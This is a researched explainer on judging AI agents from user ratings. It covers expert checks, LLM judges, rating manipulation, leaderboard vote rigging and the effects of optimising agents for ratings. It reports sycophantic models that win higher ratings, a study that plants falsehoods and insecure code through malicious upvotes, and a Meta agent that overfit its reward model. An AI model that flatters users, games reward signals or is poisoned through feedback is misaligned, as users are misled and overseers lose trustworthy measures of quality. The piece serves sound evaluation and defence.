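Tests that count which version more people prefer can give circular results. Suppose a third of users rank version 3 first, then 2, then 1. Another third prefer 2, then 1, then 3, and the rest prefer 1, then 3, then 2. Then two-thirds of users prefer version 2 to version 1, two-thirds prefer 3 to 2, and two-thirds prefer 1 to 3.

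Sometimes the overall rating stays flat even though each release is a real improvement. Users may rate version 5 two points above version 4 during the test, then get used to it and return to their earlier ratings. After five such releases, the positivity rate is back where it started. So when the total gain measured in the tests differs from the raw trend, either one could be wrong. The most direct check is to test the latest version against one from several releases back, with new users as well as regulars, since regulars may have forgotten how to use the old version.

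## Checking ratings against other measures of quality

A well-run A/B test can show that users rate version 5 higher than version 4. To find out whether version 5 also does better work, the team needs someone other than the users to judge a sample of the work.

### Drawing the sample

The sample should include interactions that nobody rated, because they make up most of the traffic. It should also be *stratified*, meaning that the team sorts interactions into groups and draws a set number at random from each. In the invented example below, a plain random sample of 1,000 would contain only about five thumbs-down ratings, too few to learn much from.

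| Version 4 | Interactions | Sampled | Experts judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 2,000 | 200 | 85% |
| Thumbs down | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| No mark | 97,500 | 600 | 78% |

To estimate accuracy across all traffic, the team weights each group by its share of interactions:

0.02 × 85% + 0.005 × 40% + 0.975 × 78% ≈ 78%

The margin of error is about three points either way. Nearly all of it comes from the unmarked group, so that group gets the largest sample.

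The positivity rate here is 80%, which is close to the true accuracy only by coincidence. Users rated about 600 wrong answers and gave about half of them a thumbs up. The ratings still carry some information, since users gave a thumbs up to 89% of the correct answers they rated.

To assess a trend, the team repeats the exercise with version 5 and checks whether the link between clicks and accuracy has changed. If only 80% of thumbs-up answers are now correct, down from 85%, a larger share of users' approvals are going to wrong answers, and a rise in the share of positive ratings is weaker evidence that the agent has improved. To have a good chance of detecting that drop, experts would need to check about 900 thumbs-up answers from each version.

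The team should also make these comparisons within each type of task. Suppose users rate 100 recipe answers, of which 90% are correct, and 100 tax answers, of which 60% are correct. They give a thumbs up to 90% of the recipe answers and 60% of the tax answers, and within each type, correct and wrong answers are equally likely to get one. If the team pools the two types, 78% of correct answers and 66% of wrong ones have a thumbs up, so ratings seem to track accuracy even though they don't within either type.

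Ratings can differ widely between topics. Ram, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Conversational AI*, report that Alexa Prize conversations about science and technology averaged 3.60 stars, while those about the arts averaged 2.14.

### Judging the sample

Judges should assess separately whether the agent did what the user asked, whether what it told the user was true, and whether it did anything unsafe. A single quality score would not show when an agent completes more tasks by taking more risks. Some of these checks can be automated, for example by running the tests on a piece of code.

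Checking ratings against outcomes requires records from days or weeks later, such as whether the customer reopened the complaint or whether the code is still in the project. These records also have gaps, because a customer who never comes back may be satisfied or may have gone elsewhere.

Judges shouldn't see the rating or know which version of the agent they are judging. They also shouldn't see the user's next message when they assess accuracy, because a reply like "perfect, thanks" reveals the user's opinion. They may need that message to decide whether the agent did what the user wanted, so it is best to ask about accuracy before showing it to them.

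Amazon checked star ratings against reply quality during the 2017 Alexa Prize. Trained analysts read a large share of the bots' replies and counted those that were incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. These made up between 20.8% and 28.6% of replies in the semifinals. Shortly before the finals, the rate for the three finalists was 11.2%, and their star ratings had also risen. The semifinal figures cover all 15 bots, so part of the difference comes from leaving out the weaker ones.

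Experts can't read enough conversations to follow every release, so teams often have a language model apply the experts' instructions to a larger sample. They first need to check its labels against people's. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, an expert labelled a stratified random sample of 320 responses. A second expert labelled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels or the labelling model's. The labelling model's agreement with the first expert on how each disagreement ended was modest (Cohen's kappa of 0.52), but nearly as high as the agreement between the two experts (0.54).

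Without the second expert, the researchers might have blamed the model when people also find the question hard to answer consistently. A team in this position should make the question more precise before looking for a better model. It should also repeat the check for each new version of the agent, because a model that judges version 4's short answers well may be worse at judging version 5's long ones.

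### Agreement about agents and about conversations

Users and judges can agree closely on which agents are better even when they agree very little on individual conversations. In 2017, more than a thousand Amazon employees volunteered as Alexa Prize judges. They talked to the same 15 bots as the public, without knowing which was which, and rated how coherent and engaging each conversation was. Their scores were 20% lower than the public's on average, but Ram and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the two groups' rankings of the bots.

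For single conversations, the same paper reports a correlation of only 0.352 between the stars users gave and the predictions of a model trained on 60,000 conversations. The model's typical error was 1.3 stars on a five-point scale. The ratings in the contest had a standard deviation of 1.5, so guessing the average every time would have done only a little worse.

The 0.93 comes from comparing two groups of people, and the 0.352 from comparing people with a computer's predictions. The judges also had their own conversations with the bots and never rated the public's. More importantly, the first figure compares averages over many conversations, in which the effects of individual moods and unlucky topics largely cancel out. The two figures therefore don't show that people are good judges and the model is a bad one.

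A simple model shows how much averaging can do. Suppose the bots' true average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 stars, and ratings of the same bot have a standard deviation of 1.5. If two groups share the same underlying tastes and each rates every bot *n* times, the expected correlation between their averages is about

0.3² / (0.3² + 1.5² / *n*)

With 1,000 ratings per bot from each group, the correlation between the two groups' average ratings is 0.98. But for the same bots and users, someone who knew only each bot's true average could predict single ratings with a correlation of just 0.20.

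People aren't good at predicting single ratings either, as the annotators' correlation of 0.22 in Kim and colleagues' study showed.

To compare versions of an agent, a team needs users' ratings and judges' ratings to agree on average. The two must agree on particular conversations if the team wants to find specific faults or use individual ratings as training examples.

The 0.93 correlation is encouraging for comparing versions, but it comes from only 15 bots, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.98. The bots also varied greatly in quality, which makes them easier to rank than two successive versions of one agent. With only two versions, users and judges would pick the same winner half the time by chance. Because the judges rated how coherent and engaging the bots were, their agreement with the public is little evidence that what the bots said was true.

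Ram and colleagues also combined six other measures, including the analysts' error counts and the range of topics each bot could discuss, and found that the combined measure had a correlation of 0.66 with user ratings. One of the six was the average rating from frequent users, so the check isn't fully independent.

Averaging gets rid of errors that differ from one person to the next, but not errors that most people share.

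### When users are poorly placed to judge

Ratings most obviously fail to track quality when users can't see the mistake. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo had novices solve complex problems with a chatbot that either went along with their misconceptions or corrected them. The novices relied on the agreeable chatbot when they shouldn't have in 47.4% of interactions, compared with 3% for the other, and only the group with the correcting chatbot did significantly better at the task. Yet the two groups rated their chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% of participants didn't notice the sycophancy.

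A person who knows enough to spot an error often doesn't need to ask the question, so this problem will be common wherever people use an agent to make up for what they don't know. Having other laypeople check the ratings may not help much. Crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the likes that visitors gave BlenderBot 3, but they would have missed many of the same factual errors.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, measured how much lay readers miss in emotional support. They had a model respond to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, answering each post as itself, as a friend and as a therapist. The friend and therapist responses were both more soothing than the ordinary ones. But the friend responses more often endorsed the writer's account of who was to blame, and the therapist responses more often offered another way of seeing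 things.

Lay raters found the versions similarly helpful. By majority vote, they noticed only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified, and they saw endorsement in about 14% of cases where there was none. If one version of an agent endorsed the user's account in 20% of answers and the next in 40%, raters like these would report a rise of about nine points, less than half the actual 20.

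The raters in this study read strangers' posts, and nobody measured whether the friend's answers made anyone worse off. The people who wrote the posts might have noticed more because they knew the situation, or less because they wanted someone to agree with them.

Users also misjudge answers that cause harm later. For example, a thumbs-up on a draft message to an ex-partner reflects how the draft looked before the user sent it. The best remedy is to ask the user for a second rating after a fixed delay and compare the two ratings.

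Sometimes the harm falls on people who never get to rate the agent. A customer-service agent that grants refunds to people who aren't entitled to them will please those customers at the company's expense. Cheng and colleagues ran experiments on conflicts between people, in which the other person in the conflict did not rate the replies. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in disputes where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. Those who read a reply taking their side were 28% less willing to make amends than those who read a reply agreeing with the community. They also rated the reply 9% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again.

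The experiment in which people discussed their own conflicts found the same 9% and 13%, but the researchers had told the non-sycophantic model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The result shows that people prefer an ally to a critic, but a balanced adviser might have earned better ratings than the critic did. The experiment with imagined disputes is a better test in this respect because its critical reply followed a human consensus, although people may react differently when the conflict isn't their own.

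Participants described the sycophantic model as fair or objective about as often as the other model, so they weren't knowingly choosing flattery over honesty. In another experiment with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues told some that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. This made no significant difference to how much sycophancy changed their view of the conflict or their willingness to make amends.

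Users may not want the right answer. In Naveed and Fain's study, people rated the assistant instructed to put accuracy first lower than the ordinary one, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust on a five-point scale.

However, the ratings came from 200 people discussing policy questions such as a four-day working week, which have no correct answer. The accuracy scores came from a separate test with simulated users, so the study doesn't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. The instructions probably changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so some of the lower ratings may be a reaction to its tone. When 198 other people used the same four assistants for feedback on emails they had written, an automatic grader found no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails.

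A team can test for this problem with requests whose correct answer is known but unwelcome to the user, such as a refund claim that breaks the rules. If ratings on those requests rise from one version to the next while the share of correct answers falls, the agent is probably giving in to users more often.

### Half a million rated conversations with Claude

Most of these experiments used paid participants and assistants built for the purpose. *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's study of January 2026, looks for a similar pattern in the clicks of ordinary users. The researchers sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model then rated each one, from none to severe, for three kinds of risk:

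- *Reality distortion potential:* the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. For example, the assistant confirms that the user's colleagues are conspiring against them.
- *Value judgment distortion potential:* the user hands moral judgments to the assistant, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion potential:* the user hands over personal decisions, for example by asking for a breakup message to send word for word.

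For all three, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher positivity rate than rated conversations overall. The patterns were consistent across subjects, so differences in topic popularity are unlikely to explain the result.

They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Positivity was again above average in conversations where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was far below average in those with signs that users had acted against their own values or made moral judgments that weren't really theirs. This fits the idea that people give lower ratings when they can recognize the harm, since someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong and someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy usually doesn't.

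But part of that contrast may come from how the model detected harm. The signs of distorted actions and judgments often included expressions of regret, and a user who writes that they regret listening to the assistant is already likely to click thumbs down. In a separate sample of ordinary conversations, the signs of false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and people who write that are likely to click thumbs up. The result for value judgments may also rest on few cases, since the researchers found no such cases among the 1.5 million conversations in that sample.

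The higher ratings for *potential* harm are also hard to interpret, because many of those users may have been well served. In one of the study's made-up test cases, a parent asks what to do about a toddler having a tantrum because the television is off. Two replies advise keeping it off. The study classes one as supporting disempowerment because it gives instructions, and the other as avoiding disempowerment because it adds that the parent knows the child best. A parent could reasonably prefer the first reply.

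The ratings apply to whole conversations, so a user who exchanged 50 messages with Claude may have clicked thumbs up for something unrelated to the risky part. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. People who hand over their decisions may also just rate more generously. To find out, a team would have to randomly assign some users to a version that encourages them to decide for themselves, and compare their ratings with those of other users.

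The classifier adds some uncertainty too. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a person's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If the classifier rates a conversation moderate and a person rates it mild, they still count as agreeing, yet the comparison of positivity rates depends on the boundary between those two levels.

The effect on an overall trend is probably small. In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential of any kind rose during the year but stayed below 10%. If the share doubled from 5% to 10%, and those conversations were ten points more positive than the rest, overall positivity would rise by only half a point. A team that watched only the average could therefore easily miss serious harm to a few users. It would also be wrong to attribute a five-point rise to these conversations alone.

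### When the judge is the one who is wrong

Users know what they meant by a request and often learn later how things turned out, so when a user disagrees with a judge, the team can't assume the judge is right.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) show how an automatic judge can miss what feedback contributes. They had a model insert four kinds of error, such as swapping a key name or reversing a condition, into good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. The same model and a smaller one then revised the faulty answers, with and without a comment explaining how to fix the error. The comment raised the share of errors fixed by about 9 percentage points for the larger model and 32 for the smaller one.

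Even a comment saying only that the answer was wrong helped, by about 3 and 10 points. Such a comment is the closest equivalent to a thumbs-down, although a thumbs-down doesn't show that the problem is an error.

The researchers then had a stronger model compare the two revisions as a judge. For the larger model's answers, it picked the version made without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the version made with feedback in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties. Those ratings could have been reasonable where both versions had fixed the error, but when only the version made with feedback had fixed it, the judge picked that version just 54.6% of the time. With complaints from real conversations, the judge picked correctly in 34% of such cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Ties counted as mistakes, so the 34% doesn't mean that the judge usually picked the worse answer.

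The judge picked the original answer more than 96% of the time when it was shown next to an almost identical version with planted errors. It was less reliable when the two revisions differed in many other ways. Revisions made without feedback changed style more and content less, and the judge seems to have favored the style changes.

The planted errors are stronger evidence than the real complaints because a human check agreed better with the automatic decision about whether a revision had fixed the problem (a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.24 for real complaints). But the model that planted the errors also wrote the comments on them, so those comments were meant to be right. The experiment shows that accurate complaints are useful and that a judge can overlook their effect, but not how often real users' complaints are accurate.

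Automatic judges did better in the study by Chi and colleagues, where two judges agreed substantially with clinically trained raters, while lay people missed a lot. These judges may have done better because they had a detailed list of behaviors to look for, while the judge of the revisions had to decide which of two long answers was better overall. A team should therefore ask its judge specific questions where it can.

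Using a judge that doesn't share the agent's weaknesses also helps. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had their larger model judge the smaller one's revisions. It chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the error unaided, but only 72.2% of the time on questions where it had needed the comment. If a team uses the same model for its agent and its judge, the judge is likely to approve some of the mistakes that users complain about.

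The practical way to settle a disagreement between user ratings and the judge is to read individual cases. The team can sample perhaps 50 conversations that users marked down and the judge approved, and 50 that users approved and the judge marked down. An expert then reads each one, including the user's later messages, and records whether the judge missed a fault, the user disliked a correct answer, or the request was ambiguous. If the judge missed a fault in most of the first group, the team should fix the judge before using it to overrule the ratings.

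## Detecting users who manipulate the ratings

An expert who reads the cases where users and a judge disagree may find that some ratings don't reflect the user's opinion of the answer. People give false ratings for different reasons, and the reason affects how much damage the ratings do and how a team can find them.

Some users manipulate ratings for amusement. They praise nonsense or mark down good answers, usually without caring which version of the agent they have. This mostly adds noise, but it distorts a trend if their share of the traffic changes between deployments.

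Other users manipulate ratings to change how the agent behaves later. Someone might give a thumbs up every time the agent goes along with a forbidden request, hoping the team will train on those ratings.

Organized groups or automated accounts may vote for or against a particular version. For example, users who miss version 4 might agree to give version 5 low ratings. Because their ratings all favor the same version, they can easily reverse the result of a comparison.

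When pay depends on giving feedback, as it did in CerealBar, raters may click whatever gets them to their quota fastest.

An agent can also manipulate its users into approving of it. A search for false ratings won't detect this, because those users rate the agent sincerely.

### How few false ratings it takes

Suppose version 5 has 2,000 honest ratings, 80% of them positive. If people add 51 false thumbs down, the rate becomes 1,600 / 2,051, or 78%. In general, if *n* honest ratings have a positivity rate of *p*, the number of false thumbs down needed to lower it by *d* is

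*x* = *nd* / (*p* − *d*)

Raising the rate by *d* takes *nd* / (1 − *p* − *d*) false thumbs up, or 222 for a two-point increase in this example. Lowering a popular version's rate therefore takes far fewer false ratings than raising it by the same amount.

If version 5 of an agent has 2,000 honest ratings and 80% are positive, 51 false thumbs down would lower its score to about 78%. If version 4 had 79%, just 26 would put version 5 behind. The usual margin of error doesn't account for false ratings, because it covers only chance variation. Low response rates make manipulation easier. If honest users rate 3% of interactions, their 2,000 ratings come from about 67,000 interactions, so the 51 false ratings require fewer than one interaction in a thousand. The number of false ratings needed grows only in proportion to the number of honest ones, so with 20,000 honest ratings the same drop would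 take 513 false ones.

An A/B test helps if the attackers can't tell which version they have. If each version receives 51 false thumbs down, the thumbs-up rates fall from 79% and 80% to 77% and 78%, and the gap hardly changes. But users can often recognize a version by its style, and an organized group can abandon any account assigned to the version it isn't targeting.

### Trolls in the BlenderBot 3 data

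The best public data on trolls come from Meta's BlenderBot 3. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analyzed 227,637 conversations from the chatbot's first three and a half months. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier, a model that flags offensive or dangerous text, flagged more than 5% of its messages. 60,128 conversations (26%) met this threshold. They describe the threshold as relatively arbitrary, and a single flag was enough in a conversation of fewer than 20 messages.

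This method finds people who were abusive or were testing the bot's limits, and many of them seem to have rated it honestly. Their likes were less informative than other users' likes, but still gave some indication of a message's quality. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the bot messages that users had liked and 76.6% of those with no feedback. In the other conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%.

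Adversarial conversations also had little effect on the overall rating. The percentages Xu and colleagues report imply a positivity rate of 47.6% in adversarial conversations and 51.5% in the rest. Excluding every adversarial conversation would have raised the overall rate from 50.7% to 51.5%.

Trolls could still distort a trend, because their numbers can change quickly. Far fewer conversations were adversarial in a small trial that Meta advertised before the release. After press coverage of the launch, many users brought up divisive politics or Meta and its chief executive. If a team compares ratings from a publicized launch with ratings from a quieter month, the difference may reflect a change in the amount of trolling.

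To filter out false feedback, the researchers trained a model on users' ratings and had it predict ratings it hadn't seen. They then removed users whose ratings disagreed with the predictions too often. A reward model trained on the remaining ratings classified 82.0% of test messages correctly, up from 80.7% without the filter. Training on crowdworkers' judgments instead raised accuracy to 88.8%, with about a quarter as many ratings. Crowdworkers had also labeled the test messages, which probably favored that model, but paying for careful judgments seems to have helped more than filtering.

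The filter came from *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which tested it on simulated users who labeled messages as safe or unsafe. Half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A classifier trained on all the labels had an error rate of 31%. Removing suspicious labels one at a time cut this to 19%, and also removing users with too many suspicious labels cut it to 12%. A perfect filter would have reached 8%. A user's whole record is better evidence of trolling than one odd label, which could be a slip or a fair difference of opinion.

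Even with the best filter, 46% of the data removed was good. All the filters failed against trolls who wrote subtly offensive messages and always labeled them safe. Most filters made the classifier worse than using no filter, probably because it had no correctly labeled examples of such messages to learn from.

### Votes on public leaderboards

Most research on organized voting concerns Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a website that ranks language models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model with the Bradley–Terry formula. If models A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a voter prefers A is

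*e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ)

The site calculates all the scores together from all the votes, so a model's rank can change because of a vote between two other models, for instance if that vote lowers a close rival's score.

The models' names are hidden until after the vote, but attackers can often recognize a model by how it writes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that simple classifiers and well-chosen prompts identified most models with more than 95% accuracy. In a simulation based on 1.7 million real votes, moving one of the top five models by one place took between 163 and 3,125 false votes, and usually fewer than 1,000. But the site picks models at random, so an attacker has to submit many prompts before the target model appears. Moving the second-placed model to first place took 696 votes, and casting them required 45,000 prompts.

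Attackers can avoid most of the wait for their target model to appear by voting on every pair they see. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that this could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. Using about 100,000 real votes, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, moved many models up two or three places by manipulating fewer than 2% of the votes. The number of manipulated votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, so LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million, should be much harder to shift.

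Careless voters can also distort rankings. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of the votes in a public dataset with random ones, which moved two of the three models they tested by five places.

These are simulations, and in early 2025 Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings. But Zhao and colleagues used an automated program to get votes past the live site's bot detection, choosing "tie" each time to avoid distorting the results.

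Changes in rank can make manipulation look more powerful than it is, because many models have nearly the same score. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing exactly the right 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top model. A team that compares two versions' positivity rates can at least see how small the gap is.

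The hardest manipulation to detect involves no false votes. Fleisig and colleagues simulated people who voted honestly but only used prompts that suited their favorite model. Extra prompts in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd to 18th. Fans of version 5 could do the same by rating it only on tasks it does well. Checking users' honesty wouldn't reveal this, but comparing the versions on a fixed mix of tasks would limit the effect.

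### Upvotes that plant a behavior

If a team trains an agent on its users' ratings, a few users may be able to change the agent itself. *FDI* (2024) demonstrated this kind of attack on code-generation systems, and *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested it on small open language models. In the second paper, a simulated attacker could only write prompts and rate the answers. The attacker used a prompt that sometimes led the model to make a false statement, and gave a thumbs up to the answers that contained it.

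With 200 malicious ratings among 2,000, the model's preference for a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to as much as 65% on multiple-choice questions. The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 among 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still chose fake financial news 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, only 16% of its answers contained the planted falsehood. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended coding answers after just 200 malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it already does than to teach it a new fact. They trained directly on unfiltered ratings and tested models with about 7 billion parameters, so a large commercial system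 could be much harder to manipulate.

The positivity rate would give almost no warning of such an attack. Adding 100 thumbs up to 10,000 ratings that are 80% positive raises the rate to only 80.2%. The models' scores on a general knowledge test also stayed about the same. A team that trains on ratings therefore needs to look for clusters of similar prompts and check what kinds of responses the ratings in each cluster favor.

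### Defenses and their costs

Attackers find it hard to vote when they want if the team invites randomly chosen users to rate the agent and counts only their ratings. If the software invites 1% of users, a group needs about 5,100 accounts to get 51 invitations. The software should choose users rather than sessions, because attackers could otherwise open new sessions until an invitation appears. The team gets far fewer ratings this way, so it may take weeks to detect a small difference.

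Counting one rating per user stops a single person from casting all 51 false votes. The 2025 leaderboard simulation includes a simple model of what an attack costs:

cost = ⌈*N* / *m*⌉ × *a* + *N* × *v* + *k*

Here *N* is the number of actions the attack needs, *m* is the number allowed per account, *a* is the price of an account, *v* is the cost of an action, and *k* is the one-time cost of learning to recognize the target. The brackets mean rounding up. Without limits on accounts, almost the only cost was *k*, which the researchers estimated at $440. If only one rating per account counts, 51 false ratings need 51 accounts, and requiring a phone number makes each account more expensive. But some honest users won't log in, and others may behave differently when they aren't anonymous. Counting only one rating per account also means the team loses information from regular users who rate many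 different tasks.

A team can test raters with responses it already knows to be good or bad. Suppose it uses five and flags anyone who gets at least three wrong. An honest rater who makes a mistake 5% of the time has about a 0.1% chance of being flagged, while someone clicking at random has a 50% chance. A person who always clicks thumbs up is certain to be flagged if three of the five responses are bad. These checks suit paid raters, but a team shouldn't give customers bad answers just to test them. It can instead use past answers that were plainly right or wrong, such as code that failed to run. Strategic users can still pass by answering the checks honestly.

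Signs of organized voting include dozens of new accounts rating the same version within an hour, or many accounts using one device. But honest users also complain all at once after an outage, and colleagues may share a network. Looking for linked accounts also means storing data about users' devices, which takes away some of their privacy.

Leaderboards can also compare each person's votes with what ordinary users would choose. One test computes

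*T* = −2 Σ ln Pr(*xᵢ*)

where Pr(*xᵢ*) is the probability that an ordinary user would cast vote *xᵢ*. It flags anyone whose *T* is higher than that of 99% of simulated ordinary users. This threshold would also flag about 100 of every 10,000 honest users. Attackers can avoid detection by following the public rankings whenever their target isn't involved. Publishing slightly altered scores can expose them, but it also misleads everyone else who reads the leaderboard.

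Because every detection method makes mistakes, the team should report the thumbs-up rate both with and without suspect ratings. Suppose it flags 80 of the 2,051 ratings in the earlier example, 70 thumbs down and 10 thumbs up. The rate is 78.0% with them and 80.7% without. If version 4 scored 79%, the choice between versions would depend on whether the flagged ratings are genuine, so the team should investigate them before deciding. In this example, the filter caught all 51 false ratings but also removed 19 honest complaints, so the filtered rate is higher than the true 80%.

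### Mistaking critics for trolls

Removing honest critics' ratings can distort the share of positive ratings more than trolls do. If a team wrongly discards 100 sincere thumbs down from 2,000 honest ratings, that share rises from 80% to 84%. A team that wants good results may not check carefully for this mistake.

Filters often remove honest raters because they treat disagreement as a sign of dishonesty. Suppose 80% of ratings are positive and people's opinions are independent of one another. A paid rater who always clicks thumbs up will agree with another person's rating 80% of the time. An ordinary rater will agree 68% of the time, and a careful critic who approves of half the answers only 50%. A filter based on agreement would therefore keep the paid rater and remove the critic.

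*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in two sets of real ratings, where earlier checks had identified 15% and 19% of paid raters as spammers. Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, while the filters worked best against random answers. Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average rating further from the genuine raters' average, and on one dataset no filter identified spammers more accurately than assuming there were none.

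Careful people also disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four motivated students to assess answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time, and found very little agreement. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method for finding groups of raters who disagree with the majority in a consistent way and separating their views from spam. It worked well in simulations, but it couldn't always distinguish minority views from spam when few people from the minority had rated an item.

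A long run of complaints doesn't prove that a user is trolling. If every user had an 80% chance of approving each answer, ten thumbs down in a row would happen about once in ten million times. But someone whose work is unusually hard for the agent might approve only 40% of its answers. Among 1,000 such users each rating ten answers, about six would honestly give all ten a thumbs down.

Flagging ratings for how people gave them is safer than flagging them for being negative. Linked accounts are good evidence of manipulation, as is a thumbs down from someone who has just written that the answer solved the problem. The team should look for false praise as carefully as false complaints, and have someone who doesn't know which version of the agent was used read a sample of the flagged conversations. If most of the complaints in that sample describe real faults, the filter is removing legitimate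 criticism.

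## What happens when an agent is optimised for ratings

Ratings can mislead even when every user is sincere, because the team acts on them. Always releasing the highest-rated candidate is a mild way of optimising for ratings. Training on ratings is a stronger way, because it searches far more possible agents than a team could test.

### Picking the best-rated candidate

Suppose an agent's rating has two parts. *Substance* is whatever makes users better off, and *appeal* is whatever else raises the rating, such as flattery or a cheerful tone.

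rating = substance + appeal

Suppose also that the team builds 20 candidates, and that substance and appeal vary independently among them, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The ratings then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 20 normally distributed values is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's rating is on average 1.87 × 1.41 ≈ 2.64 above the mean. Substance and appeal contribute equally to the spread of ratings, so the winner is on average 1.32 above the mean in each.

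If appeal is harmless, the team has done fairly well. It would have gained 1.87 in substance by measuring substance directly, and it got 1.32. But suppose each unit of appeal does *h* times as much harm as a unit of substance does good. The winner's net value, compared with the average candidate, is

1.32 × (1 − *h*)

If *h* is more than 1, the best-rated candidate is worse than average, so the team would have done better to pick at random. Testing more candidates makes the result worse. With *h* at 1.5, the best-rated of 20 candidates is 0.66 below average and the best-rated of 200 is 0.97 below.

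An *h* above 1 seems unlikely for a coding agent, where a cheerful tone mostly wastes a little time. It is easier to imagine for an agent that people ask whether to stop taking a medicine. But the threshold also depends on how much the candidates vary. If *σₛ²* is the variance of substance and *σₐ²* the variance of appeal, the share of the gain that comes from substance is

*σₛ²* / (*σₛ²* + *σₐ²*)

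If the variance of appeal is 4 instead of 1, substance makes up only a fifth of the gain, and the winner is worse than average once *h* exceeds a quarter. A mature product could end up in this position because, after the team has made the easy improvements, its candidates may differ little in substance while their tone is still just as easy to change.

The result depends less on the assumption of independence than one might expect. With equal variances, half the gain comes from each part whatever the correlation between them, although a negative correlation makes the total gain smaller. Real ratings also include luck, which accounts for some of the apparent gain. The assumption that harm grows in proportion to appeal is probably the weakest, since warmth may do good in small amounts and harm in large ones. The model also assumes that the team cannot measure appeal separately, but a team that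 counts how often each candidate endorses whatever the user believes can reject the worst flatterers before it looks at the ratings.

Mild selection adds up if the team repeats it. Choosing the better of two candidates raises the rating by 0.80 on average. Doing this five times raises it by about 4.0, which is more than choosing the best of 20 once. This assumes that the candidates in each round vary as much around the previous winner as the original candidates varied. Half of the total gain still comes from appeal.

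### From choosing to training

Training can repeat the same kind of selection thousands of times. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe one such procedure at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. The agent writes four answers to a prompt, reward models score them, and training makes answers like the highest-scoring one more likely. The researchers ran on the order of 10,000 updates, each on a batch of 128.

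Training also tends to favour the changes that raise the score most easily. An agent can sound more cheerful by changing a few words, but to answer tax law questions correctly it may need knowledge it doesn't have. Appeal could then account for far more than half of the gain in ratings.

Making an agent more appealing can also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to answer more warmly gave wrong answers more often. The error rate rose by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a false belief and would have been pleased by agreement.

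### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

CharacterFlywheel, Meta's project on AI characters for social chat, is the fullest public record of a company optimising an agent on its users' behaviour over many versions. Nie and colleagues built 15 versions from January 2024 to April 2025. They developed seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight afterwards on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. They compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

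Seven of the eight public releases increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the product, and 19.4% in depth, which reflects how much active users used it.

The researchers couldn't train directly on engagement, because it is measured across many people over a week rather than for each answer. Instead, they had annotators choose the more engaging of two answers and trained reward models to predict those choices. Before a release, they calculated a *win rate*, the percentage of prompts for which a reward model chose the new version's answer over the old version's. A win rate of 50% means that neither version's answers were chosen more often.

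Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% according to the reward model for user traffic. Successful versions had scored between 50% and 65%, so by this measure version 12 was an unusually large improvement. According to the reward model for internal traffic, its win rate was only 43.7%, which means the old version scored higher more often. In the A/B test, breadth rose by just 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

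Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the agent too hard against one reward model, and that it had started giving answers that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. They also noticed a jump in emoji use, but that can't be the whole explanation, because emoji use had already jumped in version 11, which raised depth by 18.2%.

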